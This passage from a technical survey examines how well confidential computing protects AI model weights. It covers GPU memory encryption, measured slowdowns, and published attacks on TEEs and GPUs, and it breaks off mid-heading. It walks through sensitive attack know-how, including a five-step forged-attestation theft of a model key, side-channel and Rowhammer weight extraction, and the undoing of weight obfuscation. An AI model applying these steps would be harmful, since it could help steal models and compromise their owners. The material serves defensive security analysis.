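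Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory depends on the product. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has its memory chips outside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's release notes state that the card encrypts everything passing between the two. The same notes describe confidential mode on Hopper and the B200 but make no such statement about either. NVIDIA's white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories", but the earlier Hopper paper uses the same phrase about a chip whose memory is not encrypted, so the phrase does not show that the B200 encrypts its memory. Asad and Grunseid's list of what the hardware encrypts includes copies over PCIe, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs, but not GPU memory.

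| Chip | Weights in GPU memory | Traffic between host and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell B200 | Very probably plaintext behind access controls | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Blackwell RTX PRO 6000 | Encrypted on the way to and from the memory chips | Encrypted | Not applicable: one GPU per virtual machine in the 2025 release |

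NVIDIA encrypts the RTX PRO 6000's memory, which counts against Jain and colleagues' argument that encrypting GPU memory would be too slow, although this card's memory is considerably slower than the B200's. The memory's location seems to matter at least as much as its speed, since NVIDIA encrypts the memory that a probe could reach.

The firewall stops most attackers, such as a curious administrator, either way. The difference matters for an attacker who can get past the firewall or open the chip's package. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a probe between the processor and the GPU, but say the design doesn't cover "sophisticated physical attacks".

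### What it costs

Researchers have measured the slowdown many times, and their results range from almost nothing to more than a third, partly because they calculate percentages differently. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but it divides the loss by the slower, protected speed. Divided by the normal, unprotected speed, as most readers would expect, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

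Schambach and colleagues probably also calculated their percentages relative to the protected speed. They report a throughput overhead of 63 percent for single requests to an 8-billion-weight model on an H200, falling to 35 percent for batches of 64. If throughput had fallen by 63 percent, each token would have taken about 2.7 times as long, but they measured an increase of only 74 percent in the time per token. On that reading, throughput fell by roughly 39 percent for single requests and 26 percent for batches of 64.

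| Study | Hardware and conditions | Throughput lost, relative to normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 on Google Cloud, models of 7 and 30 billion weights | 15% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, prompts and answers of 128 tokens | Probably 26–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, modified software | Usually under 1% |
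| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, modified software, long answers | 1.5% and about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, modified software | 1.0–7.5% |

The lowest figures come from companies with a stake in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if confidential inference slows models only slightly. NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal in its summary, but its own measurements include a loss of 7.5 percent at 128 simultaneous requests. Neither result looks fabricated, and Asad and Grunseid are open about the conditions that produced poor numbers, but they chose a favourable case for their headline figure of "about 1 to 3 percent".

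On the same eight-GPU system, the performance loss varied with the workload. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests, it was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048. The loss also rose to about 5 percent at 64 or more simultaneous requests. The headline figure for training omits a run that stored numbers in eight bits instead of sixteen, in which each step took 24 percent longer.

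Delay can grow more than throughput falls. Wang and colleagues sent requests at a fixed rate and found that, in protected mode, the first token took 22 percent longer to arrive with the smaller model and 28 percent longer with the larger one. The larger model stopped gaining speed at about 32 simultaneous requests in protected mode, compared with about 40 normally. An operator who tests it only under light load would therefore buy too few GPUs. They suggest setting aside 15 to 25 percent more capacity as a first guess. Their machine had Secure Boot, one of the start-up checks, turned off, and they do not claim it was fully secure.

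An owner can also avoid GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel processors and lost less than 10 percent of throughput to the TEE. They conclude that this is sometimes cheaper than using a confidential H100. But the largest of the three models, with 70 billion weights, did not fit in the memory attached to one processor. When spread across two, it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which they treat as the slowest acceptable speed for a reader. Protection slowed machines that used both processors by 12 to 24 percent, partly because the link between the processors also has to encrypt its traffic.

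### Where the time goes

Calculation is hardly slower inside a TEE, since the GPU multiplies plaintext weights as usual. The delays come from traffic across the TEE's boundary. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs, and traced most of the slowdown on a single GPU to two kinds of traffic.

The first is the launch command for each kernel, which the host and the GPU encrypt in protected mode. This adds very little time per command, but a language model needs a great many commands. To isolate the effect, Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates producing one token for each of eight users at once, with 181 kernel launches and no serving software. They compared sending the launches one at a time with recording the whole sequence beforehand as a CUDA graph, which the host can start with a single command.

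| | Unprotected | Protected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel launch | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 12.25 µs |
| Step with 181 separate launches | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| The same step as one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

Recording the step as a graph removes nearly all of the penalty, which is strong evidence that the launches cause it. Asad and Grunseid go further and attribute the whole slowdown to the 12 extra microseconds per launch. That does not add up:

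181 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2,217 µs

This accounts for about 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds, and leaves 1.5 unexplained.

Some of the remainder probably comes from lost overlap between the host's work and the GPU's. In the unprotected run, the launches took 181 × 3.45 ≈ 624 microseconds of the host's time, but the step was only 144 microseconds longer than the graph version. The other 480 microseconds must have passed while the GPU was busy with earlier kernels. If encryption makes the GPU wait for each command, those 480 microseconds are added to the step, and the unexplained part shrinks to about 1.0 millisecond, or 5.6 microseconds per launch.

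The launches in a realistic step may take longer than the isolated ones. Each would have to take about 21 microseconds instead of 15.7 for the numbers to add up without any overlap. That is plausible, because Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch when the server's eight GPUs were grouped together, and they advise treating 12 extra microseconds as a minimum. Some of their timing runs also needed a debugging mode that itself slows the GPU. They did not separate these effects, so any explanation of the last millisecond is a guess.

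The second kind of crossing happens after every step, when the serving software copies the new tokens from the GPU back to the host. Normally the GPU starts the next step during this copy. In protected mode the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. With an 8-billion-weight model and the standard version of SGLang, a popular serving program, the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74 percent, and throughput fell by 39 percent.

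The remedy is to change the software so that a separate worker does the copying while the main program carries on. In Asad and Grunseid's test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. With a 72-billion-weight model, the modified software kept the loss within about half a percent at every level of load they tried, though the loss was still 6.5 percent for one combination of long prompts and long answers. In mid-2026 the standard serving programs did not yet include the change, which may explain why several of the studies above found much larger losses, but none of those studies traced the cause closely enough to confirm this.

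The contribution of each crossing in a real service is less certain than the paper suggests. In a test with vLLM, protection lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid first attribute the whole increase to about 185 launches per step, but later cite it as an example of the waiting caused by token copies. Both causes fit the increase, but they cannot each account for all of it.

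### Encrypted links between GPUs

Using several GPUs adds a further slowdown that software cannot remove. Encryption takes between 10 and 18 percent of the bandwidth of the links between them. Short messages are slowed more, with a small write from one GPU to another taking 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

How much performance a service loses to this protection depends on how the owner divides the model among GPUs. One method, tensor parallelism, cuts each layer's matrices into pieces, and the GPUs must combine their partial results at every layer. In a test that divided the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, in this way, the loss grew from 9.0 percent with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5 percent with 32,000. In a different model, where each GPU calculated the attention layers on its own, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent as prompts grew longer. Using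 fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. On the same model, four B200s had half the loss of eight because fewer GPUs took part in each encrypted exchange, and they delivered 94 percent of the throughput of eight.

Start-up also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured protected transfers from the host to the GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, where the unprotected speed was 51.6. A 16-gigabyte model that would normally transfer in a third of a second therefore needs between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds. Adding processor threads does not help, since only about one core does the encryption for each GPU, and with 16 threads the speed fell by nearly half. The delay occurs once per start, as long as all the weights fit in GPU memory. A model too large for that would be delayed repeatedly, because it has to keep fetching weights from the host while it runs.

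Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of the B200's roughly 183 gigabytes of memory. Power consumption did not rise in any of the tests, and it fell in the slow configurations because the GPU spent more time waiting.

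## How protected hardware has been broken

Protected hardware depends on the keys inside the processor staying secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted one of those keys from a fully updated Intel server, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. As they describe in *TEE.fail*, they put a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and used it to recover the key without breaking the cipher.

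### Ciphertexts that repeat

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt main memory with a method whose output depends only on the key, the address and the data. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An observer who cannot decrypt the ciphertext can still recognise it, and once they have worked out which value it represents, they can identify that value whenever it returns to that address. Over time they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and the values they represent.

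Intel's first version of SGX avoided this by mixing a fresh number into every write. The processor has to keep track of these numbers, which works for a small protected memory but not for the gigabytes a virtual machine needs, according to *Obelix* (2025), a paper on defending programs against such leaks. Chuang and colleagues say that giving up the fresh numbers let Intel raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Server processors also lost the checks that would detect altered or outdated data.

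A dictionary works only when there are few possible values. The cipher encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so sixteen 8-bit weights share one ciphertext. They can take 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many to list. An observer could not look up the example neuron's 3 and −2 if they were encrypted in the same block as fourteen unknown weights.

The program that signs attestation evidence is an easier target. For each signature, it picks a secret one-time number and processes it in short pieces, using each piece to select an entry from a table. If the pieces are four bits long, the table has only 16 entries. The observer notes the ciphertext of each entry as the program fills the table, then sees which entries it fetches, and so learns the number piece by piece. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the permanent signing key from the signature. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature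 to obtain an Intel key.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, on a server with AMD's Zen 5 processor. The signing code was written to take the same time whatever the secret is, but this does not protect against an observer who recognises values instead of measuring time. The processor's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not cover the wires to the memory modules.

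Earlier research had put the price of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at about 170,000 dollars. That figure goes back to a 2020 attack by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The attack revealed only the addresses a program used. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron instead. Their interposer covers one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. An attacker therefore needs to open the server and control its software, and a host operator can do both.

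### Passing off an unprotected machine as protected

Attestation under both SGX and TDX depends on a key that Intel has certified for each machine. With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report describing any software they liked, on any processor. Suppose a broker holds the master key for the neuron's encrypted file. A thief with a stolen attestation key could get the weights like this:

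1. The thief's ordinary, unprotected computer asks the broker for a challenge.
2. The thief creates a transport key and writes a report containing the challenge, the measurement of the approved software, and the transport key. None of that software has to be running.
3. The thief signs the report with the stolen key.
4. The broker finds a valid signature from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine, and sends the master key encrypted for the thief's transport key.
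5. The thief decrypts the file and reads W = (3, −2).

The checks in Weight Custody Manifest all pass here, because the thief has signed every item they examine. Encrypted links and firewalls in the GPU do not help, because the weights never reach a protected GPU. The thief does not need access to the machine that normally runs the model, and could get the key from a single server bought second-hand.

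A broker may also ask for evidence from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed this check by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, which did not require breaking NVIDIA's chip. They demonstrated the attack on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs inside TDX. A notebook server and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. The attack exposed the users of those programs. The researchers do not report stealing a company's weights, but a broker that accepted the same evidence would have released the model key.

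One remedy is for the broker to accept only particular processors, or only machines in a known location, and several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. These would stop a thief whose key came from another server, but not someone who attacks an approved machine. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key directly from a program that the blockchain system Secret Network runs inside SGX, and used it to obtain the master key shared by the whole network. An attacker could presumably extract a broker's transport key from a genuine machine in the same way.

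Attackers can sometimes steal attestation keys without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors that recovers the seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. The attack exploits flaws in the firmware of the chip's security processor and in the circuit that protects the chip's permanent secrets.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

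A few weeks before TEE.fail, researchers disclosed two related attacks on servers with the older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, came from largely the same team as TEE.fail and uses the same dictionary principle. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack costs about 1,000 dollars, including the logic analyser that records the signals.

Battering RAM changes the traffic as well as reading it. Its interposer works normally at first, then redirects some addresses so that two of them lead to the same place in memory. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, this defeats the firmware checks that the manufacturers added after an earlier attack by the same group, because the redirection begins only once the machine is running. The attacker can also save an old ciphertext and put it back. If the owner had corrected the neuron's first weight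 from 3 to 4, the attacker could restore the earlier ciphertext, and the processor would decrypt it to 3 without detecting the change.

| Attack | Equipment | Hardware tested | What the researchers obtained | Use on AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | 5th-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Language-model front end passed as protected |
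| WireTap | About $1,000 | 3rd-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | SGX attestation key | None reported |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers, DDR4 | Ability to read and write SGX-protected memory | None reported |

All three attacks need someone to install hardware inside the server. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could do this, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

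### What the manufacturers say they never promised

Intel and AMD both say that their products do not guarantee protection against physical attacks of this kind. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy and no integrity protection against someone with physical access. It does not plan to list the flaws in the public register of software and hardware vulnerabilities. For attacks like Battering RAM, it recommends an integrity mode available on its more recent server processors. That mode would do little against TEE.fail, because TEE.fail only reads data.

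Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company's announcement on the later attack, keeps to the same position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. NVIDIA had already excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from its own promise, although an interposer that a hobbyist can solder is not very sophisticated.

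New software will not fix the encryption, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic. It notes that the version of SGX for personal computers, which resisted these attacks, has disappeared partly because it was slow.

The manufacturers' position is defensible for a model in a large cloud. The cloud company guards its buildings, has a reputation to lose, and can show which processors it controls. Intel recommends choosing such a provider. A bribed technician remains a risk, but the model owner has blocked the much larger number of people who could attack through software.

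The same position leaves the owner with very little protection on a customer's premises. The customer has the server, controls its operating system, can spend weeks on the attack, and is the party the owner wants to hide the weights from. The server would pass a location check, and its processor would be on the list of approved ones. A later inspection may also miss an attack that leaves no trace. Confidential computing still stops the customer's ordinary administrators from copying the weights, so stealing them would take a deliberate attack. If the customer is willing to attack, the owner has to rely on the contract, or on guards and seals that the customer does not control.

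### Weights that show in ciphertext patterns

Attackers cannot build a dictionary of weights, but weights can leak through the results they produce. HyperTheft, which the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates to 2024, extracted model weights from patterns in the ciphertext.

The neuron shows in simplified form how this can happen. Many networks replace every negative sum with zero. The inputs (5, 4) give 7, but (1, 4) gives 3·1 − 2·4 = −5, which becomes 0. If the rest of the 16-byte block stays the same, every zero at that address has the same ciphertext. An observer who recognises that ciphertext learns that w₁·1 + w₂·4 is zero or less. This rules out many pairs of weights, and other inputs rule out more.

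Attacks of this type need no special equipment where the host's software can read the encrypted memory. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding prevents this on its newer processors, but an attacker with an interposer can still read the encrypted memory. The leak affects networks that run on the main processor, such as the Llama models that Chrapek and colleagues ran inside TDX. On a confidential GPU, most intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the main processor's encryption does not cover and an interposer in a memory slot cannot reach.

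### Electromagnetic leaks from GPUs

A chip also gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it processes, even if its memory is encrypted. When a circuit overwrites a register, the energy it uses depends on how many bits change. Suppose the neuron multiplies a weight of 3 by an input of 5 and writes the product, 15, to an empty register. In binary, 15 is 00001111, so four bits change. An attacker who guessed that the weight was 4 would expect 20, or 00010100, and only two changes. One measurement isn't enough to identify the weight, because the signal is noisy and several possible weights would change the same number of bits. The attacker repeats the measurement with many known inputs and keeps the guess that best fits the results.

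In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in modern NVIDIA GPUs. They held a probe directly over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, and recorded its signals with a fast oscilloscope. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of recordings needed, while the earlier attack in *BarraCUDA* needed millions. By combining signals from several moments when the chip used the same weight, they recovered one weight from about 10,000 recordings.

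The attack was easier because the attackers chose the inputs and could set most of them to zero, which isolates one weight at a time. An attacker can't zero the inputs to a language model's weights in the same way, because the model first turns each token into a fixed list of numbers.

Horvath and colleagues also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running the one-billion-weight model Llama 3.2 1B. They used a software-defined radio instead of the very expensive oscilloscope that such a fast chip would normally require. They still detected signals related to the weights when the antenna was a metre away, behind glass. They then tried to identify one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven preceding weights. That left 5,106 candidates for each. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, but only fifth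 and twelfth for the other two.

Without those seven known weights, the attacker would face up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. Horvath and colleagues say the long-distance attack is not yet practical. They point out that if the owner had adapted a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, a thief might need only those weights. Each one would still be just as hard to steal.

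Neither chip was running in confidential mode, but that mode would probably not help much, because a confidential GPU also multiplies plaintext weights. Metal shielding would block the signal at a distance, but someone who can open the machine can remove the shield. Protection at close range therefore requires changing the calculation itself, for example by shuffling its order or mixing in random numbers.

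### Timing another customer's GPU

An attacker can learn something about a model by renting another GPU in the same machine. Each GPU has its own memory, but both may use the same host memory, and one customer's traffic can slow the other's. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, measured how long the attacker's GPU took to read its own data from host memory. When the victim's GPU wrote 4 gigabytes per second, each of the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer if the victim spread its writes over a large area of memory than if it kept reusing a small one. This is probably because writing to many different addresses forces the system to look up many address translations, which are also stored in host memory.

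The attacker needs no administrator rights and no equipment. Song and colleagues used the length of each slowdown to estimate how much text a language model was producing, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths. They could also tell refusals from answers with up to 95.5 percent accuracy for models that give short refusals and long answers. They tested five models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on servers with RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 cards.

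The attack does not reveal weights, and it works only when the model keeps sending data to host memory, for instance because the model does not fit on the GPU. It failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. A standard vLLM server whose transfers came in short bursts also produced no usable signal.

The same channel is more dangerous when a trojan inside the victim's software uses it to send secrets out. Song and colleagues transmitted 20 bits per second this way. A 16-gigabyte model would take about 200 years, but the 32-byte key that decrypts its file would take 13 seconds:

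32·8 / 20 = 12.8 s

Encrypting the transfers does not hide how long they last. Confidential mode might weaken the signal, since it sends data through a reusable bounce buffer, but only a test could confirm this. Song and colleagues reduced the attacker to guessing by placing the two customers on separate memory controllers, and also by making the victim's memory use look constant.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

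The attacks on GPU memory in *GPUBreach* (May 2026) need no equipment, only permission to run a program on the victim's GPU. Lin and colleagues searched six sections of one RTX A6000's memory and found 34 bits they could flip, nine of which were useful for taking control of the memory map. Finding a useful bit took about three hours. The attacking program then gained access to all of the GPU's memory in less than 20 seconds.

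Copying out a language model of about 16 gigabytes then took a minute and a half. Lin and colleagues compared statistics of the stolen data with those of known models and correctly identified the model's family, even when someone had trained the model further. They did not rebuild a working copy, but the block-sorting method of Jain and colleagues suggests that a thief could.

For sabotage, the attack has an advantage over altering a model file, because a change made in GPU memory after start-up would leave the signed attestation report unchanged. The altered matrix library that ruined five image classifiers changed their running time by less than 7 percent. Lin and colleagues took under two hours to find which of 5,436 candidate instructions to change. They also used the compromised GPU to take over the host computer, by forging messages that NVIDIA's driver trusted.

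Lin and colleagues produced real bit flips only on the A6000. They simulated the flips on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card to test the later steps of the attack. NVIDIA's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that Rowhammer may affect, and the company told the researchers that it might update the notice.

Error correction blocks the attack in its present form, but Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential mode as unknown. The memory feature that the attack exploits remains available in that mode. However, customers do not share a GPU there, so the attacker would first have to get the program into the victim's own virtual machine. The researchers recommend storing the memory map away from ordinary data, or adding authentication tags to it so that the GPU detects a changed entry before using it.

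## Scrambling the weights on an unprotected processor

Many phones, robots and older servers have a small TEE on the main processor but no confidential GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside such a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Researchers have therefore looked for a compromise in which the TEE stores a few secrets and an ordinary GPU does the heavy arithmetic on disguised weights.

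The example neuron shows the idea. The model owner multiplies the weights (3, −2) by two secret factors, 2 and 5, and puts the result, (6, −10), on the GPU. The factors stay in the TEE. When the input (5, 4) arrives, the TEE divides it by the same factors and sends (2.5, 0.8) to the GPU, which calculates:

6·2.5 + (−10)·0.8 = 15 − 8 = 7

The output is correct, even though the GPU never holds the true weights or input. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the TEE performs only 4,096 divisions, while the GPU performs almost 17 million multiplications. In a language model, the TEE usually also performs the lighter steps between the matrix multiplications.

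### Recovering the factors from a public model

Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which means training it a little further on their own data. This changes most weights only slightly. Suppose the public model's weights for the neuron are (2.9, −2.1). A thief who controls the GPU can divide the disguised weights by the public ones:

6 / 2.9 ≈ 2.07 and −10 / −2.1 ≈ 4.76

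If the thief knows that the factors are whole numbers, they round these to 2 and 5 and recover (3, −2).

If the factors are arbitrary, the thief cannot work out a factor from one weight, since dividing 6 by 2.07 only gives back the public value of 2.9. But a real layer uses the same factor for a whole row or column of weights. Suppose three neurons multiply the first input by 3, 1 and 4, and the owner doubles these weights to 6, 2 and 8. The proportions are still 3 to 1 to 4, so the thief needs only the factor to recover all three weights. They can estimate it from the public model, then correct the estimate by training briefly on the private model's answers. Shuffling the columns adds little protection, because the thief can match each disguised column to the public column with the most similar proportions.

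Zhang and colleagues tested five kinds of partial protection against a thief who had the public model and made queries equal in number to less than 1 percent of the training examples. The stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 4.24 times when the model had no protection. Their own proposal, TEESlice, splits the model before training it rather than after. The owner leaves the public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that run only in the TEE, so no private weights leave it. They report less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial schemes and no loss of accuracy, but an owner who has already fine-tuned a model would have to train it again.

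### SOTER, ShadowNet, NNSplitter and GroupCover

SOTER (2022) keeps some randomly chosen layers in the TEE and multiplies the weights of each other layer by a single secret number. If that number is 4, the GPU holds the weights (3, −2) as (12, −8) and returns 28, which the TEE divides by 4 to get 7. The GPU receives the input undisguised.

ShadowNet (2023) shuffles and transforms the filters of an image network, which are small grids of weights, and adds noise to the inputs. The noise matters because the device's owner can often choose the inputs. In the opening example, the GPU returns the true output, so a thief who also knows the true inputs can calculate the weights without any public model. The input (5, 4) gives 7 and (1, 4) gives −5. Lowering the first number by 4 lowers the output by 12, so the first weight is 3 and the second must be −2.

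NNSplitter (2023) alters only the most important weights, which it finds by reinforcement learning (automated trial and error). If the owner replaces the 3 with 0.4, the GPU returns 0.4·5 − 8 = −6, and the TEE adds the missing 2.6·5 = 13. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) reports that NNSplitter changes only 0.002 percent of the weights. This takes little computation, but the thief can read the other 99.998 percent. The altered weights also stand out because they form clusters, whereas the weights of a trained network form a smooth curve when sorted by size. A thief can find the clusters and retrain only those weights.

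GroupCover (2024) discovered this weakness and used the similarity between public and private weights to undo SOTER's disguise. Its own scheme mixes weights together, so that a disguised filter no longer corresponds to a single original. The scheme resists these comparisons better, but the extra mixing and unmixing slow the model considerably.

### Why combining disguises did not help

Designers responded to such attacks by combining several disguises. In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, proved that this has a limit. The disguises in seven published schemes all reduce to four operations, and any combination of them fits one formula:

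W̃ = (W + S + L) · D · Π

W is the true weight matrix and W̃ is what the GPU receives. S changes a few scattered weights. L adds a low-rank pattern, in which every column is a weighted sum of the same few columns. D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Designers chose these operations because the TEE can undo each one with little computation.

Each of these changes also leaves most of the information in place. Rescaling and shuffling preserve the proportions within a column, and S leaves nearly all weights unchanged. In the tests on BERT, a language model whose columns have 768 entries, L was a mixture of two columns, so it could disturb only two of 768 independent directions.

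Their attack, Collapse, exploits all of this. Some TEEs change their secrets every few rounds to stop a thief from accumulating observations, but each change gives the thief another disguised copy of the same weights. Collapse compares at least four copies to remove L, matches the columns to the public model, replaces suspicious weights with public ones, and then briefly trains the result.

| Scheme | Disguise | Accuracy when training from the disguised weights | Accuracy after Collapse |
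|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank pattern | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Rescales columns | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles columns | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Adds a pattern, rescales and shuffles | 41.0% | 90.3% |

A thief with the undisguised weights reached 91.1 percent, and one with only the public model and the same small set of examples reached 62.5 percent. The disguises therefore stopped a thief who used the weights as they were, but not one who knew how to undo the disguises. Zhou and colleagues ran each test once, on sorting tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and their largest model had 1.5 billion weights. They also attacked each scheme's matrix disguise on its own, not the complete system.

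They propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns with columns and rows with rows. It reduced the thief's accuracy to 62.2 percent, about the same as using the public model alone. But they tested it against Collapse without adapting the attack, and they explicitly do not claim that it would survive an attack designed for it.

Their timings also cast doubt on the compromise itself. One block of BERT took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak and 903 with the new disguise, of which the GPU's calculation took about 5. Disguising the data, moving it between the TEE and the GPU, and restoring the results took the rest. Zhou and colleagues used an unoptimised Python prototype, so a better one would be faster. But the GPU's speed helps little when the data has to pass through the TEE after every multiplication.

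### MirageNet: decoys and shared filters

MirageNet, from January 2026, protects image classifiers. For each layer, the owner generates a few random filters, subtracts a secret mixture of them from every real filter, adds decoys and shuffles the result. Suppose the random filter is (4, 1) and the secret coefficient is 0.5. The owner subtracts (2, 0.5) from the neuron's weights, leaving (1, −2.5). For the input (5, 4), the GPU gets −5 from the disguised weights and 24 from the random filter. The TEE combines them and ignores whatever the decoys produce:

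−5 + 0.5·24 = 7

The full system also adds noise to the inputs. Zheng and colleagues assume a thief who sees everything outside the TEE, knows the method and the architecture, has the matching public model, and may have up to 10 percent of the training data. The protected networks were exactly as accurate as the originals on three small image collections. The published timings cover only AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which ran at 71 percent of the speed of the TEE-and-GPU baseline with this system and 56 percent with GroupCover.

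The security result is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues divided the accuracy of the stolen copy by the accuracy of a copy made from the model's answers alone. The ratio was 2.60 for an unprotected model, 2.25 for SOTER, 1.95 for ShadowNet, 1.14 for GroupCover and 0.56 for MirageNet. A thief can always get a ratio of 1 by ignoring the disguised weights and using only the answers. The attack on MirageNet did worse than that, so the 0.56, which Zheng and colleagues present as a great improvement, is weak evidence of how well a better attack could do.

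One feature of the design may make a better attack possible. In the algorithm as Zheng and colleagues print it, every filter in a layer has the same mixture subtracted. Suppose a second neuron has weights (1, 1), which become (−1, 0.5). The true weights of the two neurons differ by (2, −3), and so do the disguised weights:

(1, −2.5) − (−1, 0.5) = (2, −3)

The secret mixture has cancelled out. It is the simplest kind of low-rank pattern, which Collapse was built to remove. The decoys and the shuffling would still hinder this attack, which nobody has reported trying, but the paper does not rule it out. The paper appears unfinished, since its abstract still contains a note to insert the correct speed figure.

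### LoREnc: removing the largest patterns

LoREnc (May 2026) removes part of the weights instead of adding to them. Suppose two neurons have the weights (3, −2) and (6, −5). These are close to one and two times the pattern (3, −2). An owner could hide the pattern and its multipliers, leaving only the remainders (0, 0) and (0, −1) on the device. LoREnc finds the four patterns that account for most of a real weight matrix and moves them into the model's LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. It then moves part of the adapter into the TEE to serve as a key.

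Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, tested this mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the key, the model's pictures matched the original's apart from negligible rounding errors. Without it, the pictures were badly degraded, and their score for matching the prompts dropped from 0.267 to 0.118. Language models failed too, with GPT-2 repeating a single word and a quotation mark. The method increased the model's size by 0.19 percent and its running time by 0.22 percent. The time figure covers only one block in the middle of the network, because the phone used for the test had too little memory for the whole model.

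Ahn and colleagues consider a thief who has every file on the device but not the key, and who tries to repair the model by fine-tuning it or by comparing several of its adapters. They aim for practical resistance to these attacks and do not claim that recovery is cryptographically impossible. Training on 100,000 images brought the score back up to 0.231, about three-quarters of the way to full recovery. NNSplitter did much worse, since training on 1,000 images restored the full score.

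If the owner built the protected model from a public one, a thief might be able to take the missing patterns from the public version, much as Collapse does. Ahn and colleagues did not test this. They also keep the key in the TEE without explaining how the GPU uses it safely during inference. If the key's numbers reach ordinary memory, a thief can copy them there. If the TEE does the part of the calculation that uses the key, the reported 0.22 percent may leave out the overhead of moving data back and forth.

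### Noise that repeats

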